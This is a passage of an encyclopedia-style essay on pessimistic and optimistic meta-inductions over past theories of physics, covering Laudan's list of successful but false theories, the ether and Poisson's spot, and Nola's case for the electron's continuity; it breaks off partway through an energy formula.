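# Pessimistic and Optimistic Inductions over Past Theories of Physics

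## Arguing from past theories to future ones

The pessimistic meta-induction is an argument in the philosophy of science that today's successful theories will probably prove false. Its premise is that scientists once accepted many theories that gave correct predictions but later proved false or posited things that do not exist. Defenders of optimistic inductions start from the same history, but they pick out something that survived past changes of theory, such as an equation or a kind of particle, and expect the corresponding part of present science to survive the next change too. Most of the dispute concerns physics, where the discarded theories include some of the most accurate that anyone had produced.

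### The form of the argument

Induction is reasoning from cases one has examined to cases one has not. A person who has seen several hundred ravens, all of them black, expects the next one to be black. The conclusion may be wrong even if every observation was right, and how far to trust it depends on how many ravens the person saw, how varied they were, and whether there is any reason to think that colour runs true in the species. A meta-induction has the same form, with theories in place of ravens:

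- Past theories of a certain class had some feature, and that feature disappeared (or survived) when new theories replaced them.
- So the same feature of present theories in that class will probably disappear (or survive) when new theories replace them.

The form leaves three things open: which past theories count as instances, which feature to track, and which theories to project the result onto.

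An induction over past theories needs a list of instances, and theories are hard to count. Newtonian mechanics might be one instance, or its treatments of planets, tides and pendulums might be several. Medieval astronomers' crystalline spheres might belong on the same list as nineteenth-century electromagnetism, or might be too primitive to count as evidence about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that nobody can start assembling the inductive evidence before settling how to individuate theories and judge their success. Shaw (2014) argues in *Evaluating and Explaining the Success of Science* that the historian's method also matters. Borrowing from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he contrasts a historian who looks for hard facts and generalisations from them with one who looks for bold conjectures and the experiments that overthrew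 them. Two such historians could draw up different lists from the same records.

The choice of feature raises a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman found in induction generally. Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit equally well with predicting that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and with predicting that they will be blue. In *Theory Construction and The Projectability of Meta-Inductive Arguments*, Hetzroni argues that every induction includes a choice among possible classifications, that the evidence never forces this choice, and that background knowledge has to guide it. He applies this to lessons about how to construct theories and distinguishes his use of "meta-induction"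 from the pessimists' use, but the difficulty looks the same for anyone who generalises about theories.

Whether a change of theory counts as a failure or a success can depend on which feature of the theories is tracked, as the move from Newton's theory of gravity to general relativity shows. In Newton's theory, the sun holds the planets in their orbits by a force that acts across empty space. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, there is no such force. Mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest path available through the curved region. Someone who tracks entities will count this change as a failure, because gravitational force dropped out of the fundamental account, while someone who tracks predictions of planetary positions will count it as a success. General relativity gives very nearly the same figures for the planets as Newton's theory, and more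 accurate ones where the difference is large enough to measure. For instance, Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century (roughly an eightieth of a degree) more than Newtonian calculations allow for, and general relativity accounts for the extra amount.

Gyenis (2025), in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, says that the same history of physics can support both a pessimistic and an optimistic induction without a mistake in either, and that both conclusions may be true. His optimistic induction concerns whether later physics can still tell apart the situations that earlier physics could.

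Pessimistic arguments differ in how far they project the record of past theories. In 1981 the philosopher William Newton-Smith stated the pessimistic case with a time limit, claiming that scientists will discover any theory to be false within, say, 200 years. He added that the evidence might even support the conclusion that no theory humans ever discover will be strictly true. This second claim needs much more support from the same record, because it covers theories that nobody has thought of and whose evidence nobody has seen. Optimists face a similar problem. Shaw points out that showing continuity in one episode, or a handful, does not answer a pessimist who generalises about science as a whole, unless the optimist can generalise too.

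### Realism and the argument from success

Pessimists usually argue against scientific realism, the view that successful mature theories are at least approximately true, including in their claims about things nobody can observe. Shaw adopts the philosopher Stathis Psillos's division of realism into three claims. The first is that the world has a definite structure that does not depend on our minds. The second is that scientific theories are true or false descriptions of that world, and their terms are meant to refer to real things. The third is that theories that predict well are approximately true, and that later scientists mostly retain them. No study of past science could establish that a mind-independent world exists, but historical evidence can bear on the two claims about theories.

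Realists' best-known argument is the no-miracles argument. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave it its standard wording in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Physicists use theories about unobservable things to predict what instruments will register, and the predictions come out right, sometimes to many decimal places. Realists argue that this would be an enormous coincidence if the theories were badly wrong about those things, but is to be expected if they are roughly correct. They therefore conclude, by inference to the best explanation, that the theories are probably roughly correct. The argument depends on a reliable link between success and truth, which the American philosopher Larry Laudan challenged in 1981 by listing theories that had succeeded but were false.

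Whether a past theory counts for or against realism depends partly on reference, the relation between a term and a real thing. "Electron" refers if there are electrons, and "caloric", the fluid that chemists once identified with heat, does not refer if there is no such fluid. On an older, descriptive account, a term refers to whatever fits the description its users give. Scientists constantly revise their descriptions, so this account makes failures of reference common. Putnam adopted a causal account, extending Saul Kripke's work on proper names. On this account, the people who introduce a term point to certain effects, and the term refers to whatever causes them. "Electricity" refers to the cause of sparks and shocks, so physicists with very different theories of electricity were disagreeing about the same thing.

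The causal account makes continuity easier to find, perhaps too easy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, reference can hardly fail on this account so long as the effects have some cause. Eighteenth-century chemists introduced "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning bodies give off. If the word meant "whatever is responsible for burning", they would have been talking about oxygen, which few people want to say. Philosophers have since tried mixed accounts in which some of the description also has to be correct. Whether a past theory supports the pessimist or the optimist can depend on how much of the description has to be correct.

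Approximate truth is a looser notion still. A theory is approximately true if it is wrong in some respects but close enough to how things are, and realists add that one false theory can be closer than another. Newton-Smith, for example, held that later theories contain more truth than earlier ones without containing more falsehood, and that this explains why they predict better. The gravity example shows that "close" is ambiguous, since Newton's theory is extremely close in its numbers for planetary orbits but much less obviously close in its account of what keeps the planets in orbit.

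Empirical success, meaning correct prediction or description of what people can observe or measure, also needs qualifying. Gyenis observes that no current theory of physics covers every observable phenomenon, fits the measurements exactly, or holds everywhere in the universe. He therefore counts a theory as successful only for selected aspects of the world, to a stated degree of approximation, and in particular regions of space and time. In this sense, Newton's theory succeeds for the positions of most planets, within small errors and over long periods, but fails close to a black hole. A success qualified in this way remains a success after physicists adopt a better theory; for example, Newtonian calculations of Jupiter's path are as accurate now as they were in 1900.

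### The "bankruptcy of science"

Doubts of this general kind are ancient. Shaw finds a forerunner in the Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who told his opponents that their own doctrine had once been undiscovered, and that an opposite and equally sound doctrine might be undiscovered now. Sextus relied only on this possibility and did not count past failures, so no historical finding could have made his argument stronger or weaker.

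The argument from the track record became a public controversy in France at the end of the nineteenth century, under the slogan of the "bankruptcy of science". Ferdinand Brunetière, a literary critic who became editor of the *Revue des Deux Mondes*, asked in an 1889 review whether natural selection might tomorrow be as forgotten as Descartes's vortices, the whirlpools of fine matter that supposedly carried the planets round. By 1893 the slogan was common enough for the novelist Émile Zola to complain about it in a speech to students, which Tolstoy reprinted in full in *Non-Acting* (1893). Zola answered that science had promised truth but never happiness. Tolstoy disputed the claim to truth. Each year, he wrote, brings discoveries that their own promoters later admit to be mistakes, and we have no right to suppose that our century is an exception. He concluded only that *some* of what now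 passes for science will look to our descendants as medieval scholasticism looks to us.

In an article of January 1895, written after a visit to the Vatican, Brunetière accused the sciences of breaking their promises to tell us where human beings come from, how we should live and what becomes of us. He called these partial failures, not total bankruptcies, in the text that Brunetière (1907) reprinted in *Questions Actuelles*, and The Spectator reported the distinction to English readers that same month. In a 1906 preface he denied ever having meant that science was bankrupt and described it as sovereign in its own domain. The 1895 article is often cited as the centre of the dispute, but in it he judged the sciences by whether they answered moral and religious questions, so a physicist whose theories all turned out true could still have failed his test.

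In April 1895 some eight hundred guests dined at Saint-Mandé in honour of the chemist Marcellin Berthelot and in protest against Brunetière, as Hocking recounts in *Brunetière and the ‘monster banquet’*. The physiologist Charles Richet had already replied to Brunetière in print on 12 January, and his reply contains what may be the earliest optimistic induction. In 1823 Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas had written that repeated failures to isolate the colouring matter of blood made it almost certain that nobody would ever find it. Richet noted that forty years later chemists had isolated and analysed this substance, haemoglobin. From this and similar cases he concluded that it is unreasonable to say that we shall never answer a given scientific question.

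One good case is enough to cast doubt on the claim that scientists will never answer a question. It gives much less support to the claim that they will answer most of their questions, since Richet chose examples that had turned out well. He was also considering whether questions get answered, while Tolstoy worried that later generations would throw the answers out. Richet conceded a good deal to that worry, because he held that science deals only with phenomena and cannot reach the inner nature of things. Berthelot argued similarly in 1897 that science establishes general relations among facts, and that no one can accuse it of abandoning claims that were never part of it. The descriptions of phenomena had indeed lasted well, but this defence excludes from science the very claims about unobservable things that realists care about.

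### What survives: Poincaré, Duhem and Boltzmann

The mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré took up the charge that science is bankrupt before a congress of physicists in Paris in 1900, and again two years later in his book *Science and Hypothesis*. He wrote that the layman sees "ruins piled upon ruins" and misses what is still useful in them. Poincaré argued that the relations between things, which physicists express in equations, last even when the pictures of the things themselves are replaced. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for light, which outlived the ether that Fresnel had supposed light to travel through. Another was the principle that Sadi Carnot found for heat engines. Carnot started from false hypotheses about heat, and physicists dropped his ideas when they learned that heat can turn into work. Rudolf Clausius later separated the sound relations from the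 rest, as one "lops off dead branches", and the result was the second law of thermodynamics.

Poincaré insisted that these relations are real and that nothing beyond them is knowable. One of his own examples is a little hard to reconcile with that view. Coulomb's electric fluids, which had seemed quaint fifteen years earlier, were returning under the name of electrons. He warned that belief in electrons might lose favor too, but physicists still believe in them more than a century later.

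Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, gave the division a more systematic form in 1906. He held that a theory has a representative part, consisting of experimental laws and the mathematics that organises them, and an explanatory part, in which physicists guess at the underlying mechanisms. He argued from the history of optics and mechanics that when a theory falls, its successor keeps the representative part, wholly or partly, and drops the explanations. He also thought that a good classification of laws tends to reflect real relations among hidden things, and that predicting new phenomena is the sign that it does. But if keeping any fragment of the representative part counts as keeping it "partly", it is hard to say what episode would have shown him to be wrong.

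The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann rejected this division between equations and hypotheses. His opponents, whom he called phenomenologists, wanted physicists to write down equations for the phenomena and treat hypotheses about atoms as temporary aids, because hypotheses keep getting overthrown. Boltzmann replied that the same history could count against equations too. We are entitled to trust them only if they have in fact stayed the same through changes of theory, and once we check the history for what stayed the same, we have no reason to check only the equations. Atoms might turn out to be a permanent part of physics. He also argued that the phenomenologists needed atomistic assumptions to construct their equations, so throwing out the assumptions would undermine the equations.

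This last argument seems weaker than the one before it. Carnot's principle outlived the false hypotheses from which he derived it, so a result can survive the failure of its derivation. But Boltzmann was right about atoms, and Einstein's theory of Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid) and Jean Perrin's experiments won over most of the leading doubters within about a decade. By 1913 the philosopher André Lalande could write that Perrin had proved atoms to be physical realities. Anyone who had strictly followed Poincaré's rule would have had to class them among the images. Whether the atom of earlier theories survived still depends on what counts as survival. Early nineteenth-century chemistry described atoms as indivisible, whereas the atoms of 1913 had internal parts, so "atom" kept its reference only if a word can refer to something its users seriously misdescribe.

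All three men rejected the bankruptcy charge by pointing to continuity, but they disagreed about what had survived. The more an optimist claims survives, the more likely it is that some past change of theory is a counterexample. An optimist who claims too little risks making a claim that no experiment could refute, a danger Poincaré noticed in connection with the conservation of energy. Whatever future experiments reveal, he wrote, we can be certain in advance that *something* will remain constant, and we can call it energy. He asked whether the principle then has any content, and answered that it does for as long as physicists can use it to predict new phenomena correctly. An optimistic induction must similarly specify what survives in a way that holds for past physics but that future physics could prove wrong.

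## The pessimistic induction: successful theories that were wrong about what exists

Brunetière and Tolstoy wrote about science in general. When philosophers returned to the track record of science in the 1970s, they asked the narrower question of whether the things described in successful theories exist.

### Putnam's and Hesse's arguments

One modern version of the argument comes from Putnam's 1975 lecture *What Is "Realism"?*, whose wording he reused in a 1978 book. Putnam was a realist who wanted to block the argument, and he began with how we talk about superseded theories. In 1913 Niels Bohr described electrons as small bodies circling a nucleus in fixed orbits, and nothing fits that description exactly. Putnam held that Bohr was still talking about electrons, because there are particles with the charge and mass he gave them, and their flow makes up the current in a wire. Putnam called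 the rule he used here the Principle of Benefit of the Doubt. If a description fails only because the speaker had some facts wrong, and it is clear how to correct it, we should take the speaker to have meant whatever fits the corrected description.

This works only as long as physicists continue to believe in something that plays roughly the electron's role. Putnam asked what would follow if they came to regard electrons as we now regard phlogiston, and if the same thing kept happening to whatever each generation postulated. He wrote that an induction would then become "overwhelmingly compelling": just as no term that scientists used more than fifty or so years ago referred to anything, no term they use now refers either, except perhaps terms for observable things. He called this meta-induction "disastrous". He thought people who accepted it would probably keep the word "true" but come to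 mean by it something like "well supported by our present theory".

Putnam rejected the premise that *no* old term referred. He thought Mendel's "gene", Dalton's "atom" and Newton's "gravitational field" all referred, while "ether" and "phlogiston" did not. A few such exceptions are enough to refute the premise, but a pessimist could still worry that most old terms failed to refer. Putnam also gave the need to block the induction as one justification for the Principle of Benefit of the Doubt. This looks a little too convenient, and a pessimist can complain that he chose his theory of reference partly to get the conclusions he wanted.

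In *Truth and the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (1977), the British philosopher Mary Hesse wrote that every scientific system is an attempt to say what the world is really made of, and that the answers have conflicted, so they cannot all be true. The latest answer could still be the true one, so Hesse added a "principle of no privilege", according to which our own theories are as liable to radical conceptual change as past theories were. If no answer has a better claim than the others, and they cannot all be true, then all of them are false.

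Hesse admitted that her principle rests on an induction from the history of science, so her argument is no stronger than the historical claim that theories' inventories of what exists keep changing radically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this claim depends on a view about reference. If Bohr's electrons are the same particles as today's, both theories include electrons in their inventories but describe them differently. A realist who claims only approximate truth can accept that. Hesse's argument therefore needs cases in which the supposed thing did not exist under any reasonable description.

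### Laudan on reference and success

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out to supply such cases. He put together his target from the writings of Putnam, Richard Boyd and Newton-Smith, and conceded that probably no realist held every part of it:

- **R1.** Theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and newer ones are closer to the truth than older ones about the same subject.
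- **R2.** The terms in these theories refer, including the terms for unobservable things.
- **R3.** Each new theory preserves the theoretical relations and apparent referents of its predecessor, which becomes a limiting case of it.
- **R4.** New theories do explain, and should explain, why their predecessors succeeded to the extent that they did.
- **R5.** R1 to R4 imply that science should succeed and are the best explanation of its success, so that success is evidence for them.

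R5 is the no-miracles argument, with realism treated as a hypothesis that scientific success confirms. Laudan welcomed this treatment because it means that history can also provide evidence against realism. He disputed R3 because older theories are often not limiting cases of their successors, and some of their successes are lost. He thought R4 was irrelevant because we should prefer a new theory with more confirmed consequences than its rival, whether or not it explains the rival's successes. His most influential arguments concern R1 and R2.

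Laudan first had to define success, since realists had mostly left it vague. He counted a theory as successful if scientists had used it to explain a broad range of things and had confirmed some of its predictions. He deliberately kept this standard low because realists want to explain why science in general works. By a very demanding standard, most of science would not count as successful, and realists would have little to explain.

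With success understood in this way, Laudan argued that a theory can refer to real things and still fail. The atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemists worked so badly that most of them gave it up for a chemistry of "elective affinities", which left out atoms and described how readily substances combine. William Prout proposed that the atoms of heavier elements are built out of hydrogen, and for most of the nineteenth century the measurements seemed to refute him. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did poorly for some thirty years before geologists accepted a heavily modified version of it in the 1960s. All three theories were about things that exist, at least if we are as charitable as Putnam. They could still fail because a theorist can name the right thing without saying much that is true about it, and predictions depend on what the theorist says.

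A theory can also succeed even though its central terms refer to nothing. Laudan pointed to theories of the "subtle fluids" of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The theory of an electrical fluid explained the attraction between oppositely charged bodies and the behaviour of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Caloric theory explained how heat is conducted and heat's role in chemical reactions. According to today's physics, neither fluid exists.

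Realists can retreat to the claim that *some* of a successful theory's central terms refer. Laudan replied that this weakens their argument for believing in unobservable things. Boyd had maintained that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its claims about unobservable causes, and realists rely on this to get from correct predictions to that belief. If the evidence supports only some unspecified part of the theory, the claims about unobservable things might be in the other part. Realists would also lose their reason for requiring new theories to keep the old referents. Laudan's reply has force against Boyd, but not against a realist who can specify which parts the evidence supports, as later selective realists tried to do.

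Laudan complained that realists had not defined approximate truth, and that the best-known definition, derived from Karl Popper, would not help them. On that definition, a theory is approximately true if it has many more true consequences than false ones. But scientists test only a small selection of a theory's consequences, and all the ones they have tested could be false. So approximate truth, in this sense, does not guarantee success. To challenge the opposite inference, from success to approximate truth, Laudan needed to assume only that a theory cannot be approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing. If there were nothing like genes, for example, no genetic theory would be close to the truth, however well it predicted.

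Any theory that succeeded while its central terms referred to nothing is then a counterexample to the inference. Laudan listed twelve:

- the crystalline spheres of the old astronomers
- humours as the key to health and disease
- effluvia, fine streams of matter that supposedly explained static electricity
- catastrophist geology, with its worldwide flood
- phlogiston
- caloric
- the vibratory theory of heat
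- vital forces in living bodies
- the ether of electromagnetism
- the ether of optics
- circular inertia, the idea that undisturbed bodies keep moving in circles
- spontaneous generation, the idea that living things arise from lifeless matter

Laudan said that he could extend the list "ad nauseam". (The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia has a thirteenth item, an ether that was supposed to cause gravity.) He gave little more than names, without describing what each theory predicted, and some of his choices are odd. If the vibratory theory of heat is the view that heat consists of vibrating particles, it was at least partly right.

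He also suggested that for every highly successful past theory whose terms we believe refer, one could find "half a dozen" successful ones whose terms do not. This ratio is a guess, because he gave no count and had said earlier in the paper that a proper test would need extensive sifting of the historical record, which he could not do there. Critics have since questioned both the ratio and how he chose his examples.

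A few of Laudan's other examples get less attention than they deserve, and they do not depend on whether a theory's terms refer. Before the 1960s, most geologists denied that continents move sideways. Chemists in the 1920s assumed that the atomic nucleus is the same all the way through. Continents and nuclei exist, and the theories worked well, but Laudan could think of no sense in which those assumptions were nearly true. Even if a realist persuaded everyone that "caloric" referred to something, they would still have to explain these examples.

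### The ether and the bright spot

The optical ether is probably the hardest item on Laudan's list for a realist. By the late 1810s Fresnel was treating light as waves in an elastic medium that fills all of space, while his rivals held, as Newton had, that light is a stream of particles. Fresnel entered his theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around edges, for a prize offered by the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson, a judge who favoured particles, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Particles travelling past the disc in straight lines would leave the centre dark. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment and found the spot.

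The calculation assumes that every point on a wave front acts as a source of new ripples, and that ripples add together where they meet. Two crests therefore reinforce each other, while a crest and a trough cancel.

Let P be the centre of the shadow. Take the flat wave front at the moment it reaches the disc, and divide it into rings around the point directly opposite P, so that each ring is half a wavelength farther from P than the one inside it. Light from neighbouring rings then reaches P out of step and tends to cancel. Write *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and so on for the amounts that the successive rings contribute. With no disc in the way, the total at P is

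*A* = *a*₁ − *a*₂ + *a*₃ − *a*₄ + … ≈ *a*₁/2

The contributions shrink very slowly from ring to ring, so each term nearly cancels half of the term before it and half of the term after it, leaving only half of the first term. A disc that covers the first *m* rings removes the first *m* terms. The remaining terms cancel in the same way, leaving a total of size about *a*ₘ₊₁/2.

Since *a*ₘ₊₁ is only slightly smaller than *a*₁, the centre of the shadow should be almost as bright as if the disc were not there. For example, suppose green light from a distant lamp falls on a disc two millimetres across, with a screen one metre behind it. The disc's rim is about half a thousandth of a millimetre farther from P than its centre is. That is roughly one wavelength, so the disc covers just the first two rings. Away from the shadow's centre, the uncovered parts of the rings no longer line up, and most of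 the shadow stays dark.

Laudan credited the prediction to Fresnel and wrote, "If that does not count as empirical success, nothing does!" Ether theorists also explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Laudan judged that atomic theorists of the same period had done far worse, although atoms exist and the ether does not. He recalled James Clerk Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Physicists abandoned the ether early in the twentieth century. They now describe light as a disturbance in electric and magnetic fields that needs no medium.

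The calculation uses waves, distances and addition, but not the ether. Selective realists conclude that the spot was evidence for waves but not for a medium. A pessimist can answer that hardly anyone in 1820 could conceive of a wave without a medium, so a realist of that time would have believed in the ether too. I think both points are correct, or at least compatible, because the evidence could have supported only waves even if people at the time couldn't have known that.

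### What the list is supposed to prove

Philosophers often treat Laudan's list as the premise of a straightforward induction: most successful theories of the past were false, so today's successful theories are probably false too. Psillos, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, reconstructed the argument in 1996 as a reductio, an argument that grants the opponent's claim in order to undermine it:

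1. Suppose that today's successful theories are close to the truth.
2. Then past theories that contradict them about what exists were not close to the truth.
3. Many of those past theories were nevertheless successful.
4. So success does not show that a theory is close to the truth, and realists have lost their reason for believing step 1.

The reductio has a weaker conclusion than the induction. If we learn that a witness has often been wrong, we lose a reason to believe what he says today, but we have not shown that it is false.

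The weaker argument also avoids a problem with the induction. Pessimists rely on current physics for their premise that there is no ether, so if they conclude by induction that current physics is probably wrong about what exists, they cast doubt on their own evidence. In the reductio, they assume current physics only for the sake of argument. Defenders of the induction can reply that two theories that contradict each other cannot both be true, so at least one successful theory was wrong. But this gives them only one false theory per conflict, and the false theory may be the older one every time. Another objection to the induction, from the encyclopedia, is that if the track record alone settled how likely a theory is to be true, there would be no point in looking for new evidence.

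Laudan's text supports the weaker conclusion. He attacked the claim that a successful theory is probably approximately true, and none of the eight conclusions at the end of his paper is that current theories are false. He wrote that nothing in the paper "refutes the possibility in principle of a realistic epistemology of science", and that all of us would like realism to be true. He came closest to a prediction when he warned realists not to rule out that a later generation may find that our central terms, like "phlogiston", refer to nothing. He also accused realists of begging the question. Their critics deny that a theory's true consequences show it to be true, so realists can't persuade them by arguing that realism must be true because it has a true consequence, the success of science.

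Still, the number of cases matters to Laudan's argument. Brad Wray reads the argument as deductive, so that a single successful but false theory, such as the ether theory, would refute the claim that all successful theories are true. But the claim Laudan set out to refute includes the word "probably", and a single exception does little to weaken such a claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Psillos compares success to flight, which remains characteristic of birds even though kiwis cannot fly. To show that success is a poor sign of truth, Laudan needed exceptions to be common, but his only figure for how common they are, the "half a dozen", was not based on a count.

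### Mature physics and the later lists

Many realists respond to Laudan's list by restricting their claim to mature sciences, which excludes theories of humours and crystalline spheres. Laudan thought that this made realism hard to test. Some realists defined a mature science as one in which older theories are limiting cases of newer ones, which makes the claim that mature sciences preserve their old theories true by definition. One of them, Władysław Krajewski, admitted this and claimed instead that every science becomes mature at some time. No observation could refute that claim, because an immature science might still mature later. Laudan added that immature sciences have had successes too, so a realist who excludes them gives up on explaining why science in general works.

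His most effective reply was that the restriction does not remove the ethers, which belong to nineteenth-century mathematical physics. Putnam himself had written that physics counts as mature if any science does. This reply saves the argument but leaves it with fewer examples. Of the twelve theories, only the two ethers and perhaps caloric clearly belong to mature physics, and three cases cannot support a ratio of six to one.

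Realists have also raised the standard of success. They now usually require novel predictions, which means roughly predictions of something that the theorist did not build the theory to fit. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013), agrees that most of Laudan's twelve drop out under this requirement, and says that phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether are still under debate. Timothy Lyons had gone looking for better examples in 2002 and published a list of thirteen, including Newtonian mechanics, Maxwell's ether theory and Bohr's atom. Vickers collected twenty, partly from Lyons. Several come from modern physics:

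| Theory | Correct prediction | What physicists no longer accept |
|---|---|---|
| Caloric theory | The speed of sound in air | Heat is a fluid |
| Lorentz's electron theory, 1890s | An electron's mass varies with its velocity | An ether |
| Bohr's atom, 1913 | The spectral lines of ionised helium | Electrons circling in fixed orbits |
| Dirac's theory of the vacuum | The positron, which experimenters found in 1932 | An infinite sea of particles, with positrons as holes in it |

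Arnold Sommerfeld's work on hydrogen may be the most striking case. Some of hydrogen's spectral lines are groups of lines very close together, which physicists call fine structure. In 1916 Sommerfeld calculated the energies behind it by supposing that the electron follows elliptical orbits and correcting those orbits for relativity. Vickers points out in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* that this gave exactly the formula Paul Dirac would derive in 1928 from a quantum theory without such orbits. Sommerfeld got the right formula without knowing that electrons have spin, which helps to produce the fine structure in Dirac's theory.

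A long list of correct predictions can be weak evidence for a theory, because some predictions are easy to get right. In 1950 Immanuel Velikovsky claimed, based on myths and ancient manuscripts, that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, and that Venus had nearly hit the Earth a few thousand years ago. He inferred that Venus must still be hot, and it is. Vickers discounts this success because the prediction was so vague that any temperature above about 50°C would have confirmed it. He also discusses the Titius–Bode law of 1764, a numerical rule for the sizes of planetary orbits. With the Earth's distance from the sun set at 10, the rule gives 4 + 3 × 2⁶ = 196 for the planet after Saturn, and Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is at about 192. But the rule puts the next planet at 388, and Neptune is at about 301, so the success with Uranus looks like luck.

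Vickers argues that his twenty cases require a response from realists, but count against realism only if the successful predictions depended on the false assumptions. This can be hard to judge. In the 1880s Gustav Kirchhoff calculated how light spreads after passing through an opening in a screen by assuming that light in the opening behaves as if the screen were not there. Modern calculations from Maxwell's equations show that this is badly wrong, yet his predicted patterns match experiments extremely well. Saatsi and Vickers concluded in *Miraculous Success?* (2010) that something other than truth can sometimes explain a theory's success. Three years later Vickers called their argument a serious oversight, because Kirchhoff's assumption contains more information than the prediction requires, and the part it does require might be roughly true.

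The newer cases also differ from Laudan's in that electrons and positrons exist. Bohr and Sommerfeld were wrong mainly about how electrons behave inside atoms. Apart from caloric and the ethers, most of the physics examples are theories that misdescribed real things. They are evidence against the view that a theory's success shows it is right about hidden mechanisms, but they give much less support to Putnam's worry that the things successful theories posit keep turning out not to exist.

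Realists have also tried to account for caloric and the ethers. Hardin and Rosenberg's *In Defense of Convergent Realism* (1982) describes two options. A realist can deny that a theory's central terms have to refer for the theory to be approximately true, or can adopt a more generous account of reference on which the terms in Laudan's examples did refer. "Ether", for instance, might have referred to the electromagnetic field. The field carries light, but it is not an elastic medium, so the second option faces the same difficulty as the claim that "phlogiston" referred to oxygen.

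### Theories nobody has thought of

The American philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed a "new induction" in 2006. It generalizes from past occasions on which scientists failed to think of a theory, so it does not depend on counting false theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every alternative they can think of. This method is good only if the true theory, or something close to it, is among those they have considered. Stanford argued that in the past it often was not. Scientists repeatedly settled on one theory when their evidence supported another at least as well, but nobody thought of the other theory until later, when scientists adopted it. He inferred that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

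Newton's theory of gravity illustrates the pattern. In 1800 astronomers had excellent evidence for it, and nearly all of that evidence would have fitted general relativity equally well. Nobody compared the two because general relativity was more than a century away and much of the mathematics it needs did not yet exist. The astronomers reasoned carefully and chose the best theory available to them, but more care would not have revealed the alternative they were missing.

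This version avoids some of the trouble over reference, since one can show that scientists overlooked a theory without settling whether "ether" referred to anything. It also explains why a theory with strong evidence might still be wrong, because the evidence may rule out every rival anyone has thought of and still leave an unknown number of others.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Psillos replies that Kyle Stanford's new induction works only in combination with the old one. Even if physicists one day adopt theories that nobody has yet imagined, a realist can welcome them as refinements, provided they keep most of what present theories say about the world. The new theories threaten realism only if they are radically different, and to show that they probably will be, Stanford needs evidence that past changes of theory were radical.

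## Optimism about entities, working assumptions and equations

Whether past changes of theory were radical depends on what lasted through them. Few pessimists deny that new theories in physics reproduce many of the correct predictions of old ones. Some optimists claim that new theories also keep the unobservable entities that the old ones described, the assumptions that produced those predictions, or the equations.

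### The electron from 1857 onwards

In *The Optimistic Meta-Induction and Ontological Continuity*, the philosopher Robert Nola (2008) reversed Putnam's "disastrous" induction. Nola conjectures that, for a large majority of the theories scientists have seriously proposed, the terms for unobservable things still refer to the same things after a fixed interval, say fifty years. If so, most of the terms in today's theories will probably still refer to the same things fifty years from now.

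He left it to historians to establish how large the majority is and offered only a quick survey. Chemists still accept nearly all the elements and compounds named over the last 200 years. Most of the subatomic particles that physicists have announced since the late nineteenth century are still in the textbooks, as are the bacteria and viruses of microbiology. The exceptions include phlogiston and N-rays, a supposed radiation that a French physicist reported in 1903 and others could not detect.

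The one case Nola worked out in detail is the electron. In 1857 the German physicist Julius Plücker passed electricity through glass tubes from which a new type of pump had removed almost all the air. At about a hundred-thousandth of atmospheric pressure the glass glowed green, and he could move the glow with a magnet. He did not know what caused it. Nola argues that physicists could refer to the cause anyway, by means of a description:

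*the kind of thing k such that, in this apparatus, instances of k produce these effects*

The idea comes from Bertrand Russell, who pointed out that we can talk about things we have never encountered, such as the centre of mass of the solar system, by describing them. Nola added the American philosopher David Lewis's refinement that a description can refer to whatever fits it best, even if nothing fits it perfectly. Suppose the police name the killer of six women "Jack the Ripper", and it turns out that someone else killed the sixth. The name still refers to the man who killed the other five.

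Nola allows these descriptions to include what physicists observed or measured, but not their guesses about the underlying causes. Plücker guessed that his "magnetic light" came from glowing particles of platinum torn off the negative electrode. This was wrong, so if the description had included his guess, nothing would have fitted it.

If the guesses are left out, physicists could disagree about what the rays were and still be talking about the same thing. Eugen Goldstein, who named them "cathode rays" in 1876, thought they were waves in the ether, while William Crookes thought they were electrically charged gas molecules. Goldstein objected that molecules in such a thin gas would travel only about 0.6 centimetres between collisions, while the rays travelled at least 90 centimetres.

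In 1897 J. J. Thomson measured the ratio of mass to charge for the particles in cathode rays. He used two methods, one based on the heat the rays delivered to a target and the other on how far electric and magnetic fields bent their path. His results ranged from 0.3 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ grams per unit of charge (the modern figure in those units is 0.57 × 10⁻⁷). His values were roughly a thousandth of the ratio for a hydrogen ion, and they did not depend on the gas in the tube or the metal of the electrodes. With this ratio, physicists could also recognise the particles outside the tubes.

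Thomson called the particles he measured "corpuscles" and wrongly speculated that all matter consists only of them. Nola concludes that "corpuscle" referred to electrons if Thomson's measurements fixed its meaning, but to nothing if his whole theory fixed it. George Stoney introduced the word "electron" in 1891 for the smallest unit of charge, and Joseph Larmor used it for a kind of twist in the ether, before other physicists applied it to Thomson's particles.

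The theory of the electron then changed several more times. For an electron with momentum *p*, mass *m* and charge *e*, at a place where the electric potential is *φ* and there is no magnetic field, classical physics gives the energy

*E* = *p*²/2*m* + *eφ*

while special relativity gives

*E* = √(*p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴) + *eφ*

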